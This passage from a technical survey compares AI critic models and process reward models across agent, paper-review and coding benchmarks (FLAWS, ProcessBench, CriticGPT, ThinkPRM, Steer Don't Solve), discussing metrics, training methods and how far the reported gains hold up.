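| Kimi-K2.5, with reasoning | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 70.1% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, with reasoning | 68.5% | 52.0% |
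| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 63.2% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 57.1% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.4% | 42.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.3% | 40.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.3% | 37.5% |

These scores are plain accuracies, so a critic can do fairly well without finding any errors. Judging by the published shares of correct steps, a critic that labelled every step +1 would get about 63% of labels right. All three Llama models and Qwen3-8B without reasoning scored lower than that, and Qwen3-8B with reasoning matched it. A critic that never reports an error would also get credit on the first-error measure for every error-free run. Since 472 of the 1,000 runs succeeded, and most steps in successful runs were correct, this credit may account for much of the roughly 40% that the weaker critics scored.

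Critics also tended to approve too much, as weak critics of mathematical proofs do. Even Gemini-3-Flash-Preview overused the +1 label, and Qwen3-30B-A3B overused it more. The critics had particular difficulty with neutral steps, which they often labelled as correct. The researchers point out that the value of such a step may become clear only later, for example when the agent does or does not use a document it has retrieved.

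Size mattered less for the Llama models than in mathematics. Llama-3.3-70B beat Llama-3.1-8B by about two points on both measures, whereas on ProcessBench the same two models scored 58.0 and 5.1. Part of this difference comes from balanced F1, which penalised the smaller model for rejecting nearly everything. But even on plain accuracy, the larger model was not always better. On τ²-Bench, it labelled 56.9% of the steps correctly, compared with 61.1% for the smaller one.

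Reasoning helped most critics. It raised Gemini-3-Flash-Preview's first-error score by almost 11 points and Kimi-K2.5's by almost 6, but GPT-5.2's fell slightly. GPT-5.2-Chat, a version tuned for conversation, beat the reasoning version on both measures. Its lead in labelling steps came mainly from BFCL and τ²-Bench, where the agent interacts over many turns. The researchers suspect that tuning for dialogue helps with such runs, while current reasoning models may be better suited to complex single-turn problems.

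### Why the first error is harder to find

Gemini-3-Flash-Preview labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of runs. The researchers suggest that an early mistake causes further errors, which are easier to recognise than the step that caused them.

The way the two measures are scored widens the gap. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 4 of a ten-step run and never recovers, so steps 4 to 10 are all labelled −1. A critic that notices nothing until step 6 still labels eight of the ten steps correctly, but it is marked wrong on finding the first error. If the critic raises one false alarm in a flawless ten-step run, it labels nine steps correctly, but the first-error measure counts the whole run as wrong.

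If this explanation is right, the gap should be wider on longer runs. The results for Gemini-3-Flash-Preview with reasoning fit this prediction:

| Part of the benchmark | Steps per run | Steps labelled correctly | First error found | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 3.6 | 75.8% | 70.4% | 5.4 |
| GAIA | 6.5 | 79.7% | 65.2% | 14.5 |
| BFCL | 10.4 | 81.8% | 64.0% | 17.8 |
| τ²-Bench | 14.2 | 83.4% | 63.6% | 19.8 |

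As runs get longer, the critic labels more of the steps correctly but finds fewer of the first errors. But the four parts differ in more than length. On HotpotQA and GAIA, many agents went wrong at the very first step, for instance by making a badly formatted tool call. On τ²-Bench, the first error tended to come later, often when the agent broke one of the company's policies, so a critic had to approve more correct steps before it reached the error.

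The two measures still rank critics in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.90 across models. Either could be used to compare critics, but knowing where an agent went wrong requires the first-error score.

Imperfect step labels can still help critics choose between runs. The researchers had critics pick one of eight attempts at each of a set of GAIA tasks. When DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning took the first attempt it expected to succeed, 56.6% of its choices were right. When it also used its step labels to choose among the attempts it expected to succeed, 64.2% were right. A perfect selector would have reached 77.4%. The percentages fit a set of 53 tasks, so the improvement is only four tasks.

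### Errors inserted into scientific papers

An error can be in many more places in a research paper than in a short solution. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find errors that other models had inserted into machine-learning papers. The benchmark has 713 paper-error pairs, 448 with errors inserted by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 265 by GPT-5. The researchers started from 623 papers accepted in 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, so some papers appear twice with different errors.

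To create an error, the model listed a paper's main claims and then rewrote one or more passages so that a claim no longer held. It also had to keep the text coherent and make the error detectable from the paper alone. The researchers removed errors that the model judged too easy. A fresh copy of the same model then searched the altered paper for the error, and the researchers discarded every error it found.

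The critics received the altered paper as a PDF and returned up to ten suspicious passages, with the most serious first. A critic succeeded if one of its passages matched a passage affected by the error. The researchers measured the match by counting how many words one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one passage into the other:

similarity = 1 − (number of word changes) / (number of words in the longer passage).

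A similarity above 0.5 counted as a match, and a language model could also accept a match that this rule missed. The procedure agreed with human annotators in 246 of the 253 cases where the annotators agreed with each other.

| Critic | Found with 1 passage | Found with up to 3 | Found with up to 10 | Average passages returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 7.7 |
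| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 3.8 |

GPT-5 led, as it did on the mathematical proofs of Hard2Verify. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last when critics could return up to ten passages, although it ranked second to GPT-5 at judging every step of those proofs. Much of this change comes from the number of passages returned, as GPT-5 returned more than twice as many as Gemini. A person checking all of GPT-5's passages would have read about 22 for every inserted error found, compared with 19 for Gemini. When critics could return up to three passages, the two were only 3.5 points apart.

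The benchmark does not penalise false alarms, and it includes no unaltered papers on which a critic should report no errors. A critic can therefore list ten doubtful passages in every paper without lowering its score. Some apparent false alarms may be real errors in the original papers that peer review missed, but the critic gets no credit for finding them.

#### What inserted errors can measure

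The low scores are partly due to the last filter. GPT-5 found 726 of the 1,358 errors of its own that reached this stage, and Gemini found 1,411 of 2,971, about half in each case. Their task was easier there because they read the source text and knew that someone had introduced an error. Still, the benchmark contains only errors that a strong model had already missed once, so its scores cannot be used to estimate how many errors models would find in ordinary papers.

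The scores show no sign that this filter put GPT-5 and Gemini at a disadvantage on their own errors. With up to ten passages, GPT-5 found 30.9% of its own inserted errors and 44.0% of Gemini's, but the other critics also did worse on GPT-5's errors. GPT-5 may write subtler errors, or it may have been stricter about removing easy ones. Only 7% of the errors it generated survived the filters, compared with 39% of Gemini's. To reduce any effect of models judging their own errors, Xi and colleagues left those results out of the overall ranking, and GPT-5 still came first.

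Some of the inserted errors are not real errors. The researchers checked 59 errors inserted by each model by hand and judged 53 of Gemini's and 57 of GPT-5's valid. The others mostly restated an assumption or limitation already in the paper. The benchmark would count these as misses for a critic that rightly passed over them.

Valid errors inserted by a language model may still differ from the ones researchers make. A model asked to break a claim in a sound paper changes a few passages, so the rest of the text may still contradict the change. A researcher who misunderstands a method is likely to repeat the misunderstanding throughout the paper, leaving fewer contradictions to notice. Real papers also contain coding mistakes and faulty data that a reader cannot detect from the text, but the instructions for FLAWS ruled out such errors.

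## Models trained as critics compared with general models

Most of the critics discussed so far are general models that follow a prompt. Training a model specifically to find errors takes data, computing power and often paid annotators, so a trained critic should at least beat the same model without that training. It also has to compete with larger general models, which don't need the extra training. Because a critic may learn to spot only the kinds of error in its training data, it should be tested on other kinds of work too.

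### How developers train a critic

The simplest method is imitation, in which developers fine-tune the critic to reproduce written critiques, often from a stronger model. *DeepCritic* (2025) starts this way, with critiques by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. For each step of a solution, the Qwen model writes an initial critique, then a more thorough one, and merges the two into one long text. A critic trained on these texts learns to re-examine its initial critique before giving a verdict. It also learns any mistakes in the texts, so developers often discard critiques whose verdicts contradict a known label.

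Most process reward models learn from labels instead of text. Developers replace the part of a language model that predicts the next word with one that outputs p, the probability that a step is sound. If y is the step's label (1 for sound, 0 for flawed), training reduces

loss = −[y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)].

A sound step that the model rates at 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one rated at 0.1 adds about 2.3. Some newer PRMs also explain their scores. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) calls them generative PRMs and describes them as writing a critique of a step and then using it to score the step. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains critics in three formats: a single verdict on the final answer, a verdict on every step, and a verdict on every step preceded by written reasoning.

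In reinforcement learning, the critic writes several critiques of the same answer, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. It may earn a reward for a right verdict or for a critique that people would rate highly. Developers can also have another model revise the answer after reading the critique, and reward the critic if the revision is right. *Stepwise Think-Critique* compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

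advantage = (reward − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

If two of eight attempts reach the right verdict and earn a reward of 1, each of them gets an advantage of about 1.7, and each of the other six gets about −0.6. Training then makes the two successful attempts more likely and the rest less likely. This method needs no example critiques to copy, but it can reward a right verdict reached by a bad argument. *DeepCritic* and *Stepwise Think-Critique* both use imitation first, to teach the format, and then reinforcement learning.

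### The claim that small critics beat GPT-3.5

The Tsinghua CriticBench includes two early models trained as critics, Auto-J and UltraCM, each with 13 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues conclude that both models surpass GPT-3.5 and that this proves the value of critique training. The table shows error F1. Each trained critic has one score, for the prompt that asks for an analysis and a verdict.

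| Critic | Verdict only | Analysis and verdict | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J-13B | – | 65.29 | – |
| UltraCM-13B | – | 61.11 | – |
| LLaMA-2-13B chat | 58.41 | 42.87 | 47.79 |
| LLaMA-2-70B chat | 67.64 | 53.20 | 59.92 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.94 | 51.44 | 59.88 |
| GPT-4 | 81.62 | 78.75 | 86.04 |

The two trained critics beat GPT-3.5 under two of its three prompts but lose to it when it gives only a verdict. GPT-4 is far ahead of both critics whichever prompt it gets.

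The metric is a bigger problem, because a critic that rejected every answer would have an error F1 of 68.1, higher than either trained critic's. Auto-J's error F1 is compatible with any accuracy from about 48%, no better than chance, to 73%, which would be decent for its time, depending on how many answers it rejected. Its lead over LLaMA-2-13B chat, a general model of the same size, is uncertain for the same reason. Without separate figures for precision and recall, the comparison is weak evidence that critique training worked.

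### Step labels from people and from final answers

ProcessBench allows a much better comparison, because Zheng and colleagues tested the same model before and after critic training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on PRM800K, a dataset of model-written solutions to MATH problems in which people labelled the individual steps. They first removed solutions to any problem that also appears in ProcessBench. The table shows balanced F1.

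| Critic | Average | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, prompted | 19.9 | 26.8 | 25.7 | 14.2 | 12.7 |
| Same model, trained on PRM800K | 56.5 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 36.4 | 59.0 | 48.0 | 19.3 | 19.2 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 31.5 | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 28.4 | 50.4 | 33.4 | 13.8 | 15.8 |
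| RLHFlow-PRM-DeepSeek-8B | 26.6 | 38.8 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 61.2 | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 |

Training nearly tripled the average score, even though the prompted model had eight attempts at each solution. Without training, the model accepted almost every solution, so part of the gain must come from learning to report errors at all. The trained 7B critic came within five points of Qwen2.5-72B, a general model ten times its size. It was slightly ahead on MATH, the source of its training problems, and 4 to 8 points behind on the other three sets. QwQ-32B-Preview and o1-mini, reasoning models from the same period, scored much higher, at 71.5 and 87.9.

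The other five PRMs, which outside groups released, do much worse on hard problems. Skywork's 7B model, which also derives from Qwen2.5-Math, beat the PRM800K model on GSM8K, but its Omni-MATH score was only 30% of its GSM8K score, compared with 65% for the PRM800K model.

Zheng and colleagues blame the way developers label each step, which is by estimating how often a model that continues from it reaches the right final answer. This works tolerably on easy problems but goes wrong on hard ones.

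Solutions to hard problems often reach the right answer through bad reasoning, so the estimate may classify a flawed step as correct.

Sound steps can also look flawed, because the model that continues them may be unable to finish the problem. If it succeeds only 5% of the time from a sound step, there is a 0.95⁸, or about 66%, chance that all eight continuations will fail and the step will get the lowest possible rating. On an easy problem, where the model succeeds 80% of the time, eight failures in a row would almost never happen.

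Zheng and colleagues add that the labels depend heavily on the model that wrote the training solutions, so a PRM may misjudge steps by other models. ProcessBench would expose this weakness because its solutions come from a mix of models.

The explanation clearly applies to Math-Shepherd and the two RLHFlow models, which roughly follow its method. It is less certain for the Skywork models, because Zheng and colleagues do not describe how Skywork labelled its data. Hard problems also have longer solutions, which lower scores under all-or-nothing scoring. But the PRM800K model judged the same solutions and its score fell much less, so length cannot be the whole cause.

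Math-Shepherd did far better in a later comparison. *Stepwise Think-Critique* tested seven PRMs on every step of solutions to five sets of mathematics problems, using the best cut-off for each PRM on each set. Math-Shepherd averaged a balanced F1 of 65.0, just behind the top score of 65.9 from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Skywork's 7B model, which had beaten Math-Shepherd on ProcessBench, came last with 53.9. Choosing cut-offs on the test data inflates every PRM's score, and all the solutions came from one small model. Still, the result suggests that Math-Shepherd's low ProcessBench scores are partly due to its cut-off and the all-or-nothing scoring.

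Newer general models have also matched or outperformed PRMs. Hard2Verify, by Pandit and colleagues, reports that the 72B version of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM scored more than twice as high as the general Qwen2.5-72B at identifying the first wrong step. But it only tied with Qwen3-14B, a newer and much smaller reasoning model without critic training, and gpt-oss-120B scored far higher than both.

### CriticGPT and inserted bugs

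A written critique is harder to reward than a step label, because people may not be able to tell whether its claims are true. To work around this, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, inserted errors into Python code written by ChatGPT and trained CriticGPT, an OpenAI model from the GPT-4 family, to comment on the code.

To train CriticGPT, researchers had contractors add subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT. Each contractor described the bug they added as if they had found it in a code review. Contractors were also asked to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably harder to find. The same contractor then rated several critiques of the altered code, knowing what a good one should mention. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these ratings, then used reinforcement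 learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse in a trial, probably because raters disagreed more about what counted as a good critique.

One program in the CriticGPT paper is meant to open files only in a folder called /safedir, so it checks that the file's path begins with "/safedir". CriticGPT found that a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir2", would also pass. In the same critique, it also flagged the program for opening files only for reading, although the task did not require writing.

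#### Comparison with human reviewers

CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. The reviewers were contractors who rate answers for ChatGPT's training. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, took about 50 minutes per program and could run the code. Other contractors, who did not know who had written each critique, preferred the models' critiques of this code to the human ones more than 80% of the time.

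CriticGPT's advantage was smaller on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, where contractors preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. A person had already noticed each of these bugs during ordinary rating, so they were easier for people to find than the inserted ones. The contractors wrote fairly short reviews and sometimes did not know the Python libraries involved, and McAleese and colleagues believe that some people could surely outperform the models.

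CriticGPT's critiques also contained many more invented bugs and trivial complaints than human critiques, though fewer than ChatGPT's did when it was prompted as a critic. Contractors who started with CriticGPT's comments and could edit or delete them wrote fuller critiques than people working alone, and invented fewer problems than CriticGPT. Other contractors preferred these joint critiques to human ones in only 60% of comparisons, slightly less often than they preferred CriticGPT's own critiques to human ones.

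The researchers could also adjust how much CriticGPT objected. They generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + c × number of passages criticised.

A larger c favours longer critiques, which report more real bugs but also more false ones. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between the two would be best for rating ChatGPT's answers.

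#### Training compared with scale

CriticGPT and the ChatGPT models in the study started from the same pretrained model, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of critic training. The researchers repeated the comparison with smaller GPT-4-type models and measured the share of inserted bugs that each missed. They estimated that ChatGPT without critic training would need about 30 times more computation in pretraining, the initial training on text, to match CriticGPT.

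This figure is what the researchers call a naive extrapolation, and it applies only to inserted bugs, which made up most of CriticGPT's training data. On natural bugs in ChatGPT's own code, the version of CriticGPT without the search over 28 candidates could be less thorough than ChatGPT, although its objections were more often sound. It had learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, and ChatGPT had more training overall. Compared with a version of ChatGPT that had a similar amount of training, CriticGPT found more of the natural bugs and made fewer false claims. Critic training therefore helped on both kinds of bug, but nobody has shown that it helped as much as a 30-fold increase in computation would on natural ones.

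A critic's comments may also contain information that a yes-or-no verdict lacks. The team trained classifiers to predict only whether a program contained an inserted bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time.

#### Work other than ordinary code

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated as flawless, most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, 6% received similarly low ratings.

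The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to, while the 6% comes from a separate check that did not select answers this way. CriticGPT evidently found many real problems outside code. But the test did not include ChatGPT as an untrained critic, so it does not show how much of this ability came from critic training.

Critics did not significantly help contractors pick the working program from a pair of competition programming solutions. The contractors had 20 minutes and judged the programs without running them. The researchers used an early critic for this test, and they had sampled ChatGPT many times to get working solutions to such hard problems. They suspect that a single critique could not find the flaws in programs that had taken so much computation to produce.

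### Critics that reason before they judge

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, used very few labels to turn reasoning models into critics called ThinkPRM. They had QwQ-32B-Preview critique solutions from PRM800K step by step, then kept 1,000 critiques that had a readable verdict on each step, agreed with the human labels and were not too long. This took about 8,000 step labels, roughly 1% of the 712,000 in PRM800K. The researchers then fine-tuned QwQ itself and three smaller R1-distilled models on these critiques. Training QwQ, the largest, took four and a half hours on a single GPU.

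In one example, a solution finds the surface area of a 4 × 2 × 2 block with a unit cube cut from one corner. The solution gives an unchanged area of 40, because the cut removes three unit squares and exposes three new ones. The 14B version of ThinkPRM writes out a doubt about this step, a description of the cut and another approach before correctly accepting the step. An ordinary PRM would give only a number, so a reader could not check how it reached its judgment.

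#### Better judgment and better-behaved output

Fine-tuning improved all four models' scores on the two Olympiad-level parts of ProcessBench. The 1.5B model gained more than 70 F1 points, but this does not show an equally large improvement in finding errors, because a model that starts giving readable verdicts will score much higher even if its judgment has hardly changed. Before fine-tuning, the models often solved the problem instead of judging the solution, or repeated themselves until they reached the output limit. Fine-tuning reduced the share of unusable outputs for every model except QwQ.

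These F1 scores are probably not comparable with those of Zheng and colleagues. The 1.5B model gained over 70 points, so its final score was above 70, whereas QwQ scored only 57.8 and 61.3 at locating errors in the same two parts. Khalifa and colleagues most likely scored whether a critic recognised that a solution contained an error, which is easier than identifying the step that contains it.

The trained 14B model, ThinkPRM, scored highest of the four. It beat QwQ, which had no extra training as a critic but is more than twice its size and wrote the critiques it was trained on. ThinkPRM's F1 was also up to 8 points higher than that of a conventional PRM trained from the same 14B model on all 712,000 labels. On 200 Omni-MATH solutions, its lead was 15 points when the researchers made it check its work for longer.

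ThinkPRM did need fewer human labels, but it also learned from QwQ's reasoning, and the labels served mainly to select good examples of that reasoning. When the researchers instead kept those whose last verdict matched the correctness of the final answer, they got almost twice as many critiques (128,000 compared with 65,000) but a much worse critic. As with conventional PRMs, checking only the final answer let in too much bad reasoning.

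The written reasoning also has drawbacks. It takes more computation than a score alone, and once ThinkPRM had marked one step as wrong, it became more likely to reject later steps.

#### Physics and code

ThinkPRM's training data contained only mathematics, so the researchers also tested it on physics and code. A general model wrote several answers to each question, and the researchers used the critic's scores to choose one. ThinkPRM led the conventional PRM by 8% on 86 graduate-level physics questions and by 4.5% on 200 programming problems. If these are percentage points, they amount to about seven questions and nine problems, so the size of the lead is uncertain. The conventional PRM got notably worse at physics when it had 32 answers to choose from. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B also did poorly on code, despite extensive training on mathematics.

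ThinkPRM also did better in these tests than the model it was trained from, particularly when there were many answers to choose from. This is some evidence that its training also helps outside mathematics. But choosing among answers is a less direct test of a critic than finding errors, because only the critic's top-ranked answer counts.

### Rewarding the verdict on the final answer

*Stepwise Think-Critique* trains a 1.5B R1-distilled model to solve mathematics problems and criticise each step as it goes. The model first learned to imitate 5,056 examples with critiques by GPT-5. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it separately for getting the final answer right and for correctly judging whether that answer was right. No reward depended directly on its verdicts about the earlier steps.

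The reward for judging the answer still improved those verdicts, as the step-level scores show:

| Training | Sound steps accepted | Flawed steps rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 94.3% | 31.1% | 45.9 |
| Reinforcement learning without the critique reward | 93.9% | 31.6% | 46.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with the critique reward | 85.1% | 57.3% | 67.4 |

Training the model to solve problems better barely changed its critiques, and only the critique reward raised the score. The model that scored 46.4 had already learned to imitate GPT-5's critiques and been through reinforcement learning, so 46.4 is not the untrained model's score.

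Much of the 21-point gain probably comes from the critic rejecting steps more readily. The share it rejected rose from 11% after imitation to 23%, while about 20% were flawed. The bell-curve model used earlier for pairs of programs gives a rough estimate of how much better the critic became at telling sound steps from flawed ones. Applied to the rates in the table, the model places the two kinds of step 1.07 standard deviations apart without the critique reward and 1.22 with it. With an ideal cut-off, the critic's balanced F1 would have been about 70 without the reward and 73 with it. By this estimate, the reward mostly corrected the critic's tendency to approve too many steps, which is still useful because a critic that misses two-thirds of the flawed steps is not much help.

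GPT-5-mini labelled the steps because nobody had labelled these solutions by hand. It was right about 90% of the time on final answers, where the truth was known. On competition problems, its step labels had a balanced F1 of 87.3 when measured against those of Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model. The small critic scored 71.0 on the same set when measured against GPT-5-mini's labels. The two scores use different standards, but they suggest that a larger general model would be well ahead of the small critic.

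The small critic's average of 67.4 was slightly higher than the best PRM's 65.9, even though the PRMs had ideal cut-offs. But the PRMs judged shorter steps than most PRMs usually do. The small critic had also learned from GPT-5, so its standards may be closer to GPT-5-mini's than the PRMs' are.

These results cover only a model's critiques of its own mathematical steps. The researchers also tested the model on ProcessBench, but it could not reliably give the number of the faulty step in the required format. Its training therefore did not carry over even to being asked to find mathematical errors in a different way.

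### Small critics for coding agents

In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained critics to guide coding agents while they work. Every 5 or 10 steps, the critic reads the record of the agent's run. It points out serious mistakes, such as repeating a failed command, and suggests a change of direction, but the agent writes all the code.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on critiques written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They trained the 4B model further on preferences. The model wrote ten critiques at each point, another language model picked the best and the worst, and training made critiques like the best one more likely. The table shows the share of issues that each of six agents resolved on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and requests from Python projects.

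| Coding agent | No critic | Untrained 4B | After imitation | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 11.4% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 24.2% | 26.2% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 9.8% | 14.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 29.8% | 35.2% | 35.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 31.2% | 34.8% |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 27.6% | 28.2% |

The fully trained critic helped every agent more than the untrained one did, by 4 to 18 points. Its training runs came from two agents, and only one of them, Qwen3-Next-80B, appears in the table, so the benefit extends to agents the critic had not seen. However, the training and test tasks came from the same group of software projects, though they involved different issues. Gandhi and colleagues also report the better of two intervals, 5 or 10 steps, for each critic, which slightly overstates how much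 all the critics help compared with having none.

As with ThinkPRM, part of the gain comes from more usable output. The 8B critic followed the required format in 43% of its responses before imitation training and 86% after. It also invented commands in 19% of its responses before training and in none after. Nearly every error the untrained critic reported was a failure to test the code.

Claude Opus 4.6, a larger general model, was a much more helpful critic than the trained 4B model. It raised Qwen3-32B's score from 8.8% to 26.8% and Qwen3-Next-80B's from 20.0% to 38.2%, while the trained 4B critic achieved about a third of these gains. However, the whole system cost $0.03 to $0.04 per issue for these two agents with the trained 8B critic, compared with $0.17 to $0.27 with Opus.

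An agent's success also depends on how much of the solution the critic supplies, not only on the critic's skill at finding errors. When Opus was free to suggest specific code, Qwen3-32B resolved 40.6% of the issues. In a sample of 50 issues, 23 of the agents' solutions had more than 30% of their lines copied from Opus. Opus was doing part of the agent's job, much as a critic in RealCritic can earn points by solving the problem itself. The researchers therefore limited their small critics to general advice.

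Issues in nine other programming languages were a harder test of transfer for the 8B critic, which was trained only on Python. With its help, Qwen3-Next-80B solved 11.7% of the issues instead of 9.7%, and Qwen3-32B solved 3.3% instead of 1.3%, a gain of only six issues out of 300 for each model. The paper's introduction reports gains of 2.6% to 3.6%, but its detailed results do not support them. The researchers also did not test the 8B model without critic training on these languages, so even the small gains may not come from the training.
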